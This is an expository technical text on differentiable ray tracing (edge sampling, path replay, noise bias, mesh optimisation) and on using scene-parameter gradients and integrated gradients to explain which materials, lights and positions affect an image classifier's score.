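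A rasteriser that leaves out shadows and reflections is a reasonable choice for studying the texture, pose or soft, distant lighting of a single matte object with a simple convex shape in front of a plain background. Shadows and reflections contribute little to such an image. They contribute much more to an image of a chair, because the seat shades the legs and the legs cast shadows on the floor.

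Leaving out a shadow can even reverse the sign of an explanation. In the two-pixel example, the classifier's score rose by 3 per unit of brightness at the seat and fell by 1 per unit at the wall. Suppose moving the lamp by one unit brightens the seat by 0.1 by lighting it more directly. In a rasteriser without shadows, the wall stays the same, so the score rises by 0.3. If the move also shifts the chair's shadow off that part of the wall, brightening the wall by 0.5, the score changes by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2. An explanation based on the rasteriser would therefore give the wrong direction for moving the lamp to raise the score.

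Reflections cause similar errors when a surface is shiny or the room is pale. In the dining room with the chrome wall, the wall mostly shows reflections of other objects. A rasteriser with matte shading would draw it as plain grey, and any derivative with respect to its roughness would not account for the reflected chairs. DIB-R++ would give the wall a metallic material but would still leave out the chairs' reflections.

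A simple check is to make the suggested change, render the scene before and after with a path tracer, and run the classifier on both images. This takes two renders and no derivatives. Using the same random numbers for both renders keeps noise out of the comparison. If the score changes in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount, the missing light probably didn't affect that finding. Hull and colleagues describe a similar practice in two studies that optimised textures and meshes with one renderer and then tested them in Blender or the game engine Unity.

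But this check only covers parameters that the rasteriser's derivatives already show to be important. A bookcase outside the picture may cast a shadow across the chair, and a red curtain behind the camera may tint the chair. In a rasteriser without shadows or indirect light, the derivative with respect to either object's parameters is exactly zero, so a search guided by that derivative will never change them.

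## Getting gradients from a ray tracer

A ray tracer follows light through a scene, so its images contain the shadows, reflections and indirect light that a basic rasteriser leaves out. Differentiating a ray tracer raises four problems. Ordinary differentiation returns wrong values when outlines move, storing every light path takes too much memory, random sampling adds noise, and gradient-based search can get stuck. Researchers now have good solutions for outlines and memory, but noise and stuck searches still need care in every experiment.

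### Outlines and shadow edges

The simplest approach is to apply automatic differentiation, the technique used to differentiate neural networks, to the ray tracer's code. *RayTracer.jl* (Pal, 2019) did this with an unmodified renderer that sends one ray through each pixel. The gradients were good enough to recover lighting and material colours from a target picture. But when Pal optimised the positions of triangle corners, the search generally diverged. The program also couldn't handle shadows properly.

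The cause is the same visibility discontinuity as in a rasteriser: a sample point doesn't register that an edge has moved until the edge crosses it. The remedy is to split the derivative of a pixel into two terms and compute each separately:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta} = \underbrace{\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,dx}_{\text{interior}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_{\text{edges}} v\,\big(f_{\text{in}} - f_{\text{out}}\big)\,ds}_{\text{boundary}}$$

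Here $f$ is the brightness at each point of the pixel, $v$ is how fast the edge moves outwards as $\theta$ increases, and $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the brightnesses just inside and just outside the edge. The interior term accounts for surfaces becoming lighter or darker, and automatic differentiation computes it correctly. The boundary term accounts for area that switches from showing one surface to showing another as the edge moves.

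The earlier pixel had an edge at 0.3 and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1. If the object also turns away from the lamp as it grows, so that its brightness falls by 0.5 per unit of growth, the interior term is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 and the boundary term is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The true derivative is therefore 0.65, but plain automatic differentiation returns −0.15, which has the wrong sign.

Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, estimates the boundary term by placing samples on the edges themselves. Li, Aittala, Durand and Lehtinen had published this method, edge sampling, in 2018. For edges that the camera sees directly, it works as follows:

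1. Project the triangles onto the screen and choose an outline edge at random, with longer edges more likely, and then a random point on it.
2. Trace two light paths, one from just to each side of the point, with the same random numbers.
3. Subtract the two brightnesses and multiply by the edge's speed.
4. Divide by the probability of choosing that point, so that the average is correct.

If another object hides the chosen point, both paths hit that object and the difference is zero, so hidden edges contribute nothing.

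A shadow's edge works the same way, with a point on the floor in place of the camera. From that point, the edge of a bookcase separates the directions that reach the lamp from those the bookcase blocks. But every point that a light path hits is a new viewpoint with its own outlines, and a scene can have millions of edges. Li's program therefore sorts the edges into a tree and skips groups that can't form an outline from the current point. It also looks for edges close to the rays it has already sent towards the lamps, because a small lamp's shadow depends on very few edges.

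In three small scenes, Li found that gradients from edge sampling agreed with central finite differences to within 1%. Edge sampling needed 16,000 to 32,000 samples per pixel, compared with 1 to 10 million for finite differences. The method assumes that triangles don't pass through each other, and it replaces point lights with small lights and perfect mirrors with slightly rough surfaces.

Another test shows why exact boundary terms matter for explanations. Li moved a flat plane to the right under a fixed lamp. The middle of the plane should look the same, so only its outline should have a nonzero derivative. OpenDR and the Neural Mesh Renderer also gave nonzero derivatives around the bright spot in the middle, where edge sampling gave zero, because they treat differences between neighbouring pixels as if the shading moved with the surface.

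### The stop sign

Li also connected the renderer to VGG16, the older classifier that Jain and colleagues later used. VGG16 correctly labelled a rendered stop sign as a street sign. The search then adjusted 2,256 parameters to lower the combined score of "street sign" and "traffic light". These parameters were the camera's pose, the light's intensity, the sun's position, and the sign's position, rotation and individual vertices. The renderer used 256 samples per pixel.

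After five iterations, the top label was "handrail". After 23 iterations, neither of the two classes was among the top five, and their combined probability was below 5%.

This experiment showed that gradients can pass from a classifier through a ray tracer to thousands of scene parameters, including ones that move outlines. It explains little about VGG16, because everything changed at once and Li didn't test which changes mattered. Li also doesn't present it as a reliable attack, since rendered scenes differ statistically from photographs.

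### Alternatives to sampling every edge

Searching for outlines at every point of a light path is slow. One alternative changes the coordinates of the integral so that the edge stays still. In the one-pixel example, the program can stretch the pixel's coordinate along with the edge while keeping the pixel's two ends fixed. With $t_0 = 0.3$ for the edge's current position and $u$ for the new coordinate, the integral becomes

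$$I(t) = \int_0^{t_0} 0.9\,\frac{t}{t_0}\,du + \int_{t_0}^{1} 0.1\,\frac{1-t}{1-t_0}\,du$$

The edge now stays at $u = t_0$ for every value of $t$. The derivative is 0.9/0.3 = 3 at each sample on the left and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 at each sample on the right. Their average over the pixel is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.8, which is the correct derivative, and no sample had to lie on the edge.

In a real scene, the program has to construct such a stretch around outlines it doesn't know in advance, usually by sending extra rays to find them. Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob published an approximate version in 2019 that left some bias. Bangaru, Li and Durand published a version without that bias in 2020, but it needs more extra rays.

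Path-space methods, also from 2020, keep the boundary term but build its light paths from the middle. The program picks a point on an edge and a direction that grazes it, then extends the path towards the camera one way and towards a lamp the other. This way, it doesn't have to search for outlines from every floor point. But many of these paths still carry no light, because they end in a dark corner or never reach the camera.

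*Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry* (Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, 2023) reduces that waste. The renderer collects ordinary light paths that pass close to an outline while it renders the image. It moves each path onto the outline and uses the results to decide where to place the boundary samples. Because the original paths carried light to the camera, the samples concentrate where the boundary term is large. The method works for triangle meshes, surfaces defined by a formula and thin fibres such as hair.

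### Memory for the light paths

Reverse-mode differentiation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Suppose that a renderer traces 64 paths per pixel with 8 bounces each and stores 100 bytes per bounce. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that takes

$$512 \times 512 \times 64 \times 8 \times 100 \text{ bytes} \approx 13.4 \text{ GB}$$

Doubling the path length or the number of paths doubles the memory. The program can process the paths in batches, for example four per pixel at a time, which reduces the total to 0.84 GB. Before processing the batches, it has to render the complete image once, because the classifier needs the whole image to supply $\partial F/\partial I$. Batches don't help enough when the paths are very long. In *Path Replay Backpropagation*, Vicini, Speierer and Jakob (2021) rendered a translucent dragon in which light scatters over a hundred times. Even with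 one path per pixel at 640 by 360 pixels, ordinary automatic differentiation filled their graphics card's memory.

Radiative backpropagation, which Nimier-David and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores no paths at all. It treats the classifier's pixel gradient as a kind of light that the camera sends into the scene. This light reflects off surfaces by the same rules as ordinary light. Wherever it lands, it adds to the gradient of that surface's parameters an amount proportional to

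$$L_i \,\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary light arriving at that point and $f_s$ is the surface's scattering function. One simulation serves any number of parameters.

$L_i$ is unknown at each bounce, so the program has to start a new light path there to estimate it. A path with $n$ bounces therefore takes about $n(n+1)/2$ steps, or 36 for 8 bounces and 8,256 for 128. Nimier-David and colleagues suggested setting $L_i$ to 1 as a shortcut, arguing that each derivative would keep its sign.

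Vicini and colleagues showed that setting the brightness of incoming light to 1 can change the sign of the gradient. Suppose making a surface rougher lowers its reflection of light from a lamp by 0.3 and raises its reflection of light from a dark corner by 0.4. If the lamp's brightness is 10 and the corner's is 0.1, the true effect is −3 + 0.04 = −2.96. With both brightnesses set to 1, the calculated effect is +0.1. In their test, a search for the roughness of a metal rabbit inside a glass container failed even when it started from the correct value.

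### Tracing the same paths twice

Path replay backpropagation, the method of Vicini and colleagues, avoids both the storage and the extra paths. The program traces each path once and keeps only the total light $L$ that the path carried and the seed, the starting value for the random numbers. It then reuses the seed to trace exactly the same path again, computing the derivatives along the way.

Take a path that runs from the camera to the chair, then to a faintly glowing wall, and then to a lamp. The chair reflects 0.5 of the light, the wall reflects 0.8 and emits 1, and the lamp emits 10. Leaving out the sampling probabilities, the path carries

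$$L = 0.5 \times (1 + 0.8 \times 10) = 4.5$$

On the second trip, when the program reaches the chair, it divides 4.5 by the chair's reflectance, 0.5, to get 9, the derivative of $L$ with respect to that reflectance. At the wall, it first subtracts the light the wall emitted, 0.5 × 1, which leaves 4. It then divides by the wall's reflectance, 0.8, to get 5, the derivative for the wall. If the classifier's score rises by 3 per unit of brightness at this pixel, the path adds 27 to the chair's gradient and 15 to the wall's. Memory use doesn't depend on the path's length, and running time grows in proportion to it.

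Vicini and colleagues measured the peak memory and the time for one gradient on an Nvidia Titan RTX, a graphics card with about 24 GB:

| Scene and parameters | Automatic differentiation | Radiative backpropagation | Path replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, surface normals | 21.6 GB, 3.3 s | 0.3 GB, 10.0 s | 0.3 GB, 6.0 s |
| Dragon, roughness texture | 21.4 GB, 9.3 s | 0.2 GB, 60.7 s | 0.1 GB, 14.7 s |
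| Living room, floor colour | 21.5 GB, 18.4 s | 0.2 GB, 128.3 s | 0.2 GB, 30.1 s |

Path replay took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as automatic differentiation but used about a hundredth of the memory. Automatic differentiation may therefore be the better choice for a simple scene with short paths. *Differentiable Geometric Acoustic Path Tracing* applies both techniques to sound in a lecture hall. Path replay needed 6.75 MiB throughout, whereas automatic differentiation needed 13.5 MiB for 4 reflections and 108 MiB for 32, and didn't finish for 64.

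### Where path replay needs changes

The basic version of path replay can't differentiate with respect to the shape of a perfect mirror or smooth glass. Such a surface sends light in exactly one direction, so tilting it moves the rest of the path. Vicini and colleagues handle this by also tracking how each path segment shifts when the previous one does, which requires one extra 4×4 matrix per path. For two glass cups, this version used 0.2 GB of memory instead of 11.5 GB but took 11.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

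Path replay also doesn't carry over directly to light tracing, which starts its paths at the lamps. Light tracing is useful for rendering caustics, the bright patterns that a glass of water casts on a table, because paths from the camera rarely reach the lamp through the glass. In ordinary path tracing, each path affects one pixel, so a single value of $\partial F/\partial I$ applies to the whole path. A path from a lamp can add light to a different pixel at every bounce, so the derivative at an early bounce depends on pixels that the second trip has not reached yet.

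*Stochastic Graph Compression for Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (Beresna and Fiume, 2026) keeps one of these contributions per path, chosen at random, and scales it up so that the average is correct. In the paper's example, automatic differentiation ran out of memory beyond 32 samples per pixel, while this method reached 1,024. *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (Beresna and Fiume, 2026) keeps every contribution by tracing each path a third time. Beresna and Fiume used these methods to recover the shape of a coiled glass light guide from a distorted image, through more than 30 reflections.

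Mitsuba 3, a widely used differentiable renderer, offers both automatic differentiation and path replay, including a version of path replay with projective sampling for outlines. *Radiative Backpropagation with Non-Static Geometry* (Worchel, Finnendahl and Alexa, 2025) tested version 3.6.4 and found that its replay methods leave out part of the interior term when a scene parameter moves a surface, which is the most important limitation for someone explaining a classifier.

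They rendered a plain slab lit from below by a second slab with a glowing pattern, and moved the upper slab away from the camera. Each point on the moving slab then received light from a different part of the pattern, so its brightness changed. Finite differences and Mitsuba 3's automatic differentiation both captured this change, but every replay method returned a derivative of zero. Handling outlines correctly doesn't fix this, because the missing part of the derivative doesn't come from outlines.

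The error comes from following a fixed direction from each point. When the point moves, a ray in that direction hits a different place, and the replay methods ignore that the new place may be brighter. Worchel and colleagues correct this by choosing points on surfaces rather than choosing directions. Each end of a segment then moves with its surface, and the program needs only those two points to compute the change. Their version converged to the reference solution in tests where the existing one did not.

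In the dining room, this error could make a classifier look insensitive to the chair's position even though moving the chair towards a bright wall would change its score. Anyone who uses replay to rank positions or shapes should check that their renderer includes the correction. They can also compare a few derivatives with finite differences computed with shared random numbers.

### Noise in the image and in its derivative

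A path tracer's image $\hat I$ and its derivative $\hat D$ are both averages over random paths. Each can be correct on average while their product is not. Suppose that a search adjusts a parameter so that one pixel matches a target value $T$, by lowering the squared error $(I - T)^2$. The gradient is $2(I-T)\,\partial I/\partial\theta$, and the program estimates it as $2(\hat I - T)\hat D$. The average of that estimate is

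$$\mathbb{E}\big[2(\hat I - T)\hat D\big] = 2(I - T)\frac{\partial I}{\partial\theta} + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat I, \hat D)$$

The covariance term appears when both estimates use the same paths, because a path that is too bright usually also has too large a derivative.

Take again the single lamp of power $\theta$, for which path $k$ carries the light $\theta g_k$ and has the derivative $g_k$. If $g_k$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance over $N$ paths is $\theta\sigma^2/N$. Setting the average gradient to zero shows where the search ends up, with $\theta^*$ for the true power:

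$$\theta = \theta^*\,\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/N}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and four paths per pixel, the estimated lamp power is half the true value. With 64 paths, it is 94% of the true value. The estimate is too low because a dimmer lamp makes a less noisy image, and noise adds to the squared error.

The remedy is to use two independent renders, one for the error and one for the derivative. The covariance is then zero, so the gradient is correct on average even with few paths. Azinović and colleagues pointed this out in 2019. Vicini and colleagues do this by first rendering an image to compute the error, then running the two matching passes of path replay with a second, independent set of random numbers.

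### Noise and a nonlinear classifier

Independent renders fully solve the problem for a squared error between images, because its derivative is linear in the image and the noise averages out. A classifier's derivative isn't linear. For example, a unit in a network might output $\max(0, I - 0.5)$, where $I$ is the rendered brightness of a pixel whose true brightness is 0.4. Without noise, the unit is off and its slope is 0. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, 16% of renders push the pixel above 0.5 and switch the unit on, so the average slope is 0.16. Using an independent render for $\partial R/\partial\theta$ doesn't change this average.

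The score itself has the same problem. For a smooth $F$ and independent noise in each pixel, the average score on noisy images is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat I)\big] \approx F(I) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial I_k^2}\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of one path at pixel $k$. The added term says how the classifier responds to grain in the image. A scene parameter that changes the amount of grain, such as the size of a lamp, can therefore seem to affect the classifier when only the noise does.

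Taking four times as many samples halves the noise and cuts the bias in the formula above to a quarter. In the example with the single unit, it reduces the share of renders that switch the unit on from 16% to 2.3%. Because of this bias, an experiment with a classifier needs more samples than ordinary inverse rendering. Li usually used 4 samples per pixel to match images but 256 for the stop sign.

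Denoising takes less computation than tracing more paths. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbors cuts independent noise to a third, which would otherwise take nine times as many paths, but it blurs the image. Neural networks trained to remove noise keep edges sharper, but they also fill in texture from their training data, so part of the measured effect comes from another network, as it does with learned generators. If the search uses a denoiser, the gradient has to pass through it too, since the classifier receives the denoised image.

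Whatever path count or denoiser the search uses, the reported classifier scores should come from new renders of the original and final scenes, made with many paths and no denoiser. Using new random numbers at every step of the search also helps. With the same seed throughout, the noise pattern stays fixed, and the search can find scene changes that exploit it.

### Searches that get stuck

Even an exact gradient describes only tiny changes. If a chair is completely hidden behind a table, the derivative with respect to its position may be zero, even though moving it 30 centimetres would bring it into view. Such zero derivatives are less common in a ray tracer than in a rasteriser, because a hidden chair can still cast a visible shadow or reflect light onto the wall.

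A search can also look further by averaging the score over random changes to the parameters:

$$\tilde F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(R(\theta + s\,\xi))\big]$$

where $\xi$ is random and $s$ sets how far the changes reach. If $\xi$ is normally distributed and $s$ is 20 centimetres, about 7% of the samples move the chair far enough to appear, so the averaged score has a slope. Fischer and Ritschel published a method of this kind in 2023. Beresna and Fiume note that its variance grows when there are many parameters, so it suits a chair's position better than the positions of all its vertices.

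Other searches stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better scene exists further away. In their tutorial *Physics-Based Differentiable Rendering*, Zhao, Gkioulekas and Bangaru (2021) add that different scenes can produce the same image. For example, a pale surface under a weak lamp can look like a dark surface under a strong one. They conclude that inverse rendering needs a good starting point.

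Two experiments suggest how to find a starting point for a gradient search. Li fitted 177 parameters of a room to a photograph, including the camera's pose and the materials, by starting with a 64 by 64 pixel image and increasing the resolution in eight stages to 512 by 512. Coarse images omit fine detail that could trap the search. *Inverse Transport Networks* (Che, Luan and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to estimate material parameters from an image, with a differentiable renderer in the training loop. The network's estimate can then serve as the starting point.

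An explanation starts from a known scene, so finding a starting point is less of a problem. But the search can still find only one of several ways to change the classifier's label, and another random start might lead to a different one. Repeating the search can show whether changing the seat's colour is the only way to change the label or just the nearest one.

### Tangled meshes

Shape is also difficult to optimise because the boundary term affects only vertices on an outline, and noise makes neighbouring vertices move in different directions. After a few large steps, triangles fold over each other and the mesh no longer describes a sensible object. Small steps avoid this but slow the search.

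Large Steps, which Nicolet, Jacobson and Jakob published in 2021, spreads each vertex's movement over its neighbourhood. Let $x$ be the vertex positions and $\mathcal{L}$ the mesh's Laplacian, a matrix that adds up the differences between each vertex and its neighbours. The basic update is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(\mathbf{1} + \lambda \mathcal{L})^{-2}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls the amount of spreading. (This formula lowers $F$.) For a long row of vertices with $\lambda = 20$, a gradient of 1 at a single vertex becomes a movement of 0.056 at that vertex, 0.055 at its neighbours, 0.039 five vertices away and 0.019 ten vertices away. The movements still add up to 1, but the row bends smoothly instead of forming a spike.

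This could also make shape explanations more meaningful than those of Liu, Tao and colleagues, whose vertices moved freely and changed the surface's shading almost piece by piece. Smooth steps make such changes harder to reach, so the search is more likely to bend a chair's leg than to roughen its surface. The original gradient is still better for ranking vertices by importance, because smoothing also assigns importance to neighbours that may have no effect.

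Another option is to avoid triangles. *Differentiable Signed Distance Function Rendering* (Vicini, Speierer and Jakob, 2022) represents a shape by a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the surface, with negative values inside the shape. The surface is where the function is zero, so there is no mesh to tangle. The method reconstructed a statue's shape and texture from 32 synthetic images. However, its shape parameters are values on a spatial grid, which makes them less useful for explanations because they are harder to name than a parameter like seat height.

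Many-Worlds inverse rendering, which Zhang, Roussel and Jakob introduced in 2024, removes the need for an initial surface near the right place. At points throughout space, the program computes whether adding a patch of surface would improve the image. Each possible patch is a separate "world" that neither shades nor reflects the others. Because the program computes whether a surface should exist instead of how an existing one should move, it doesn't need boundary samples, and a shape can appear where there was nothing. This is useful for reconstructing a scene from photographs, but less suited to explaining how a classifier responds to a particular chair, whose surface is already there.

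### Speed

Published timings vary enormously because they cover different scenes and amounts of light transport. The following ones give an idea of the range:

| Renderer | What it computed | Image | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's edge sampling | Typical small image during a search | 256 × 256, 4 samples | Graphics card | A few hundred milliseconds |
| Li's edge sampling | Effect of moving a rabbit, with shadows | 1,024 samples | Nvidia Pascal card | About 5 minutes |
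| psdr-cuda (ray tracer) | Mesh with 23,823 vertices | 1,024 × 1,024, 2 samples | Titan RTX | 2.8 milliseconds |
| PyTorch3D (rasteriser) | The same mesh | 1,024 × 1,024, 2 samples | Titan RTX | 52.5 milliseconds |

The last two rows come from Zhao and colleagues, who found ray tracing faster than rasterisation, contrary to the common view that it must be slower. However, they compared the two on a single scene with very few samples, and Zhao helped to develop psdr-cuda, the ray tracer. The faster renderer shortened the whole step by only about 5%, because the rest of each step, such as repairing the mesh, took about 1,000 milliseconds.

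For a classifier, the number of samples matters more. If an image with 4 samples takes 0.3 seconds and the time grows in proportion, one with 256 samples takes about 19 seconds, and a search with 500 steps takes 2.7 hours. That is slow for a single explanation, but the corresponding finite-difference search in the earlier example took 28 days, even at 0.1 seconds per render.

Ray tracing can therefore be combined with gradients. Li's stop sign example did this in 2018 for a scene with thousands of parameters, and path replay removed the memory limit for most scenes in 2021. But differentiating a ray tracer's code without a boundary term still gives wrong derivatives for shapes, positions and shadows. As of version 3.6.4, Mitsuba 3's replay methods also gave wrong derivatives for some moving objects. Neither problem arises for materials and lamp brightness in a fixed scene, where the main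 remaining difficulties are computing time and noise.

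## Measuring which scene parameters change a model's response

The problems with moving surfaces don't affect the dining-room example, because Beresna and Fiume ranked only materials there. Their procedure, scene-parameter saliency, measures how strongly a model's score responds to a small change in each parameter of an existing scene. An experimenter can also use gradients to build a scene that maximizes the activation of one unit in a model, and then vary the pose and lighting from that starting point.

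### Tracing a score back to materials

The saliency procedure for the dining room has five steps:

1. Render the room with Mitsuba 3, using path replay for the derivatives.
2. Run ResNet-50 on the image and take the "folding chair" logit.
3. Carry the gradient of that logit back through the network and the renderer in one pass.
4. Take the absolute value of each parameter's gradient as its saliency. A colour has three components, so its saliency is the square root of the sum of their squares.
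5. Send a ray through each pixel to find the visible object, and colour the pixel by the saliency of that object's material.

For display, the program rescales all the saliency values together to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the ranking of the parameters unchanged.

The resulting map marks the chrome wall as one of the surfaces that affect the "folding chair" score. This evidence does not establish Beresna and Fiume's conclusion that ResNet-50 recognises objects partly by their reflections and by the roughness of particular materials. A nonzero derivative for the wall's roughness means that slightly blurring its reflections would change the score. The cause could be the reflected chairs, some other reflection, or slightly different light on the real chairs. The map also covers only one class, so the wall might affect the scores of many other classes just as much. A more direct test would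 hide the chairs from the rays that leave the wall, so that the chairs disappear only from the reflection, and run the classifier again.

The colouring can also mislead because it marks the surface that has the parameter, even if the parameter affects the score through other pixels. A later paper, *Sensitivity as an Arbitrary Output Variable for Differentiable Rendering* (Beresna and Fiume, 2026), leaves it to future work to map where the influence appears in the image. It does describe forward-mode differentiation, which computes one parameter's effect on every pixel. Multiplying that effect by the classifier's pixel gradient splits the parameter's total effect on the score into contributions from single pixels.

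In the two-pixel example, the lamp's total of 2.2 is the sum of 2.4 from the seat and −0.2 from the wall. If most of the chrome wall's total came from the wall's own pixels, the cause would be its reflections, and if most came from the chairs' pixels, the cause would be the light the wall casts on them. Each parameter needs its own forward pass, so this breakdown by pixel suits the few parameters at the top of a ranking.

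### How well the rankings have held up

Beresna and Fiume also computed saliency for two scores that don't involve a neural network: the mean brightness of the image and the Unified Glare Rating, a standard measure of how uncomfortable the bright spots in a room are to look at. For glare, the most salient parameters belonged to a mirror in a living room and to metal utensils in a kitchen, while for brightness they belonged to walls, ceilings and floors. The objects the method highlights therefore depend on the score, not just on how conspicuous the objects are.

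To check the gradients, they changed each of the top-ranked parameters separately by one gradient-descent step with a learning rate of 0.01, rendered the scene again and measured how much the score changed. For glare in the kitchen, the sizes of the changes matched the ranking exactly. For brightness in the living room, the top parameter had the largest effect, but some lower-ranked ones were slightly out of order. The effects of those parameters were below 0.0001, too small to distinguish from the renderer's noise.

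Agreement in this check is good evidence that the derivatives are correct, but it can't show that the ranking is meaningful. A gradient-descent step moves a parameter by 0.01 times its gradient $g$, so the score should change by about $0.01g^2$. The parameter with the largest gradient then has the largest effect, whatever its units. Steps of equal size for every parameter would also reproduce the ranking. Beresna and Fiume report the check only for glare and brightness, so the ranking for "folding chair" has no comparable support.

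### Why units can reverse a ranking

The ranking of scene parameters by raw gradient depends on the units used. Suppose the "folding chair" score rises by 2.0 per unit of the wall's roughness, which runs from 0 to 1, and by 0.8 per metre that the chair moves towards the camera. In these units, roughness has the larger gradient. If the room is five metres long and the chair's movement is measured in room lengths, the chair's position has the larger gradient, at 4.0 per room length.

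The remedy is to multiply each gradient by the range over which the parameter can meaningfully vary:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,\big(\theta_i^{\max} - \theta_i^{\min}\big)$$

The unit in the gradient cancels against the unit in the range. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) uses this product to compare the parameters of economic models. Say that the chair has 1.5 metres of free floor, and that polished to brushed metal covers roughness values from 0.05 to 0.25:

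| Parameter | Gradient | Meaningful range | Gradient × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall's roughness | 2.0 per unit | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chair's position | 0.8 per metre | 1.5 metres | 1.2 |

The chair's position now comes first, by a factor of three. In centimetres, the product is 0.008 × 150, which is still 1.2.

The ranking depends on the range chosen for each parameter. If the wall could be made of anything, its roughness could run from 0 to 1, the product for roughness would be 2.0, and roughness would return to first place. Both rankings are correct, but the earlier one applies to different finishes of the same metal and this one applies to replacing the wall. An explanation should therefore state its ranges. The economics paper sets most of its ranges by taking a probability distribution for each parameter and cutting off the most extreme half percent at each end. For a classifier, similar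 distributions could come from measured materials or from the furniture positions in a set of photographs.

Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, describe two other scalings. One multiplies the gradient by the parameter's current value and divides by the output's. The other uses their standard deviations instead, so it accounts for how much each parameter varies. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) uses standard deviations to rank about 350 uncertain inputs of an energy model, and warns that inputs in many different units can otherwise be ranked wrongly.

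In their later paper, Beresna and Fiume suggest handling the problem of units by weighting each derivative by the parameter's current value, $\theta_i\,\partial F/\partial\theta_i$. This gives the response to a proportional change, such as making a lamp 1% brighter. The weighting works well for lamps, whose power has a natural zero and no upper limit, but badly for positions, whose zero is wherever the designer put the origin. With a derivative of 0.8, a chair 0.5 metres from the origin scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same chair measured from a corner four metres away scores 3.2, and a chair at the origin scores zero. A perfectly black surface also scores zero, even if a little grey paint would change the model's score.

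Grouping parameters raises a similar difficulty. To summarise a whole material or object, Beresna and Fiume take the square root of the sum of its squared, value-weighted gradients. Consider a wall whose single reflectance value has a gradient of 1. If the designer stores the same uniform colour as a texture with a million points, each point might have a gradient of one millionth. The root of the summed squares is then

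$$\sqrt{10^6 \times (10^{-6})^2} = 0.001$$

so the wall looks a thousand times less important because of how the file stores its colour. (Weighting by the value changes both numbers by the same factor.) Beresna and Fiume suggest a figure per component when comparing different types of parameter, but that would make this gap larger still. Adding the million signed gradients gives 1 in both cases, since the sum is the effect of painting the whole wall slightly lighter. For any group, it helps to decide on one concrete change, such as repainting or moving the object, and to report the derivative for that.

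None of these scalings can correct a wrong derivative. The maps in Beresna and Fiume's later paper omit the boundary term for moving outlines, so they can't be used to rank shapes or positions, even in the right units.

### When a zero gradient doesn't mean zero influence

A ranking can also change with the starting scene. Qian and Mahdi illustrate their methods with the formula $Y = X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + X_4$. When every input is 0.1, the derivatives are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, so $X_4$ ranks first. If $X_1$ is 0.9, its derivative rises to 1.8 and it ranks above $X_4$. They consider rankings from local derivatives valid only in a small neighbourhood, and the same limit applies to the range-scaled products above. The 1.2 for the chair's position is a valid prediction for a 1.5-metre move only if the score rises at the same rate all the way.

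The gradient can even be zero for a parameter that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $f$ would be 0 without the input. A classifier's score can flatten like this once the evidence for a class is strong enough. So can the image: if the program clips pixel values at 1, a lamp that overexposes the whole picture has a zero gradient, even though switching it off would leave the room dark. Multiplying by the range or the value doesn't help, because the product is still zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) makes this point about the product of input and gradient.

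Probabilities have near-zero gradients more often than logits do. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so a confident classifier seems insensitive to every scene parameter. Beresna and Fiume avoid this by differentiating the logit. However, a class's logit can rise while the classifier becomes less likely to choose that class. If a brighter lamp adds 2 to the "folding chair" logit and 3 to the "dining table" logit, the ranking lists the lamp as favouring folding chairs. Galella and colleagues used the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. For an image of a folding chair, it would fall by 1 if "dining table" was the runner-up. The margin is usually the better score to differentiate for explaining why the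 classifier chose one label over another.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for flat regions is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. They applied it to pixels and other network inputs. With scene parameters $\theta$ and a baseline scene $\theta'$, it would be

$$A_i = (\theta_i - \theta_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(R(\theta' + \alpha(\theta - \theta'))\big)}{\partial \theta_i}\, d\alpha$$

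In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in $f$. The units also cancel, because the method multiplies a gradient per metre by a distance in metres.

The user has to choose a baseline instead of a range. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, which makes every step between the baseline and the photograph a darker version of the photograph. A scene allows more specific baselines. To explain the effect of the chrome wall, the user could choose the same room with a matte wall as the baseline, so that only the wall's material changes from step to step.

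The contributions $A_i$ must add up to the difference between the scores of the two scenes, which can be checked with two ordinary renders. The sum will usually be wrong if the parameters include positions and the renderer leaves out the boundary term. However, computing the contributions is slow. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradients per explanation, which would take 6 to 95 minutes at the earlier estimate of 19 seconds for a 256-sample render.

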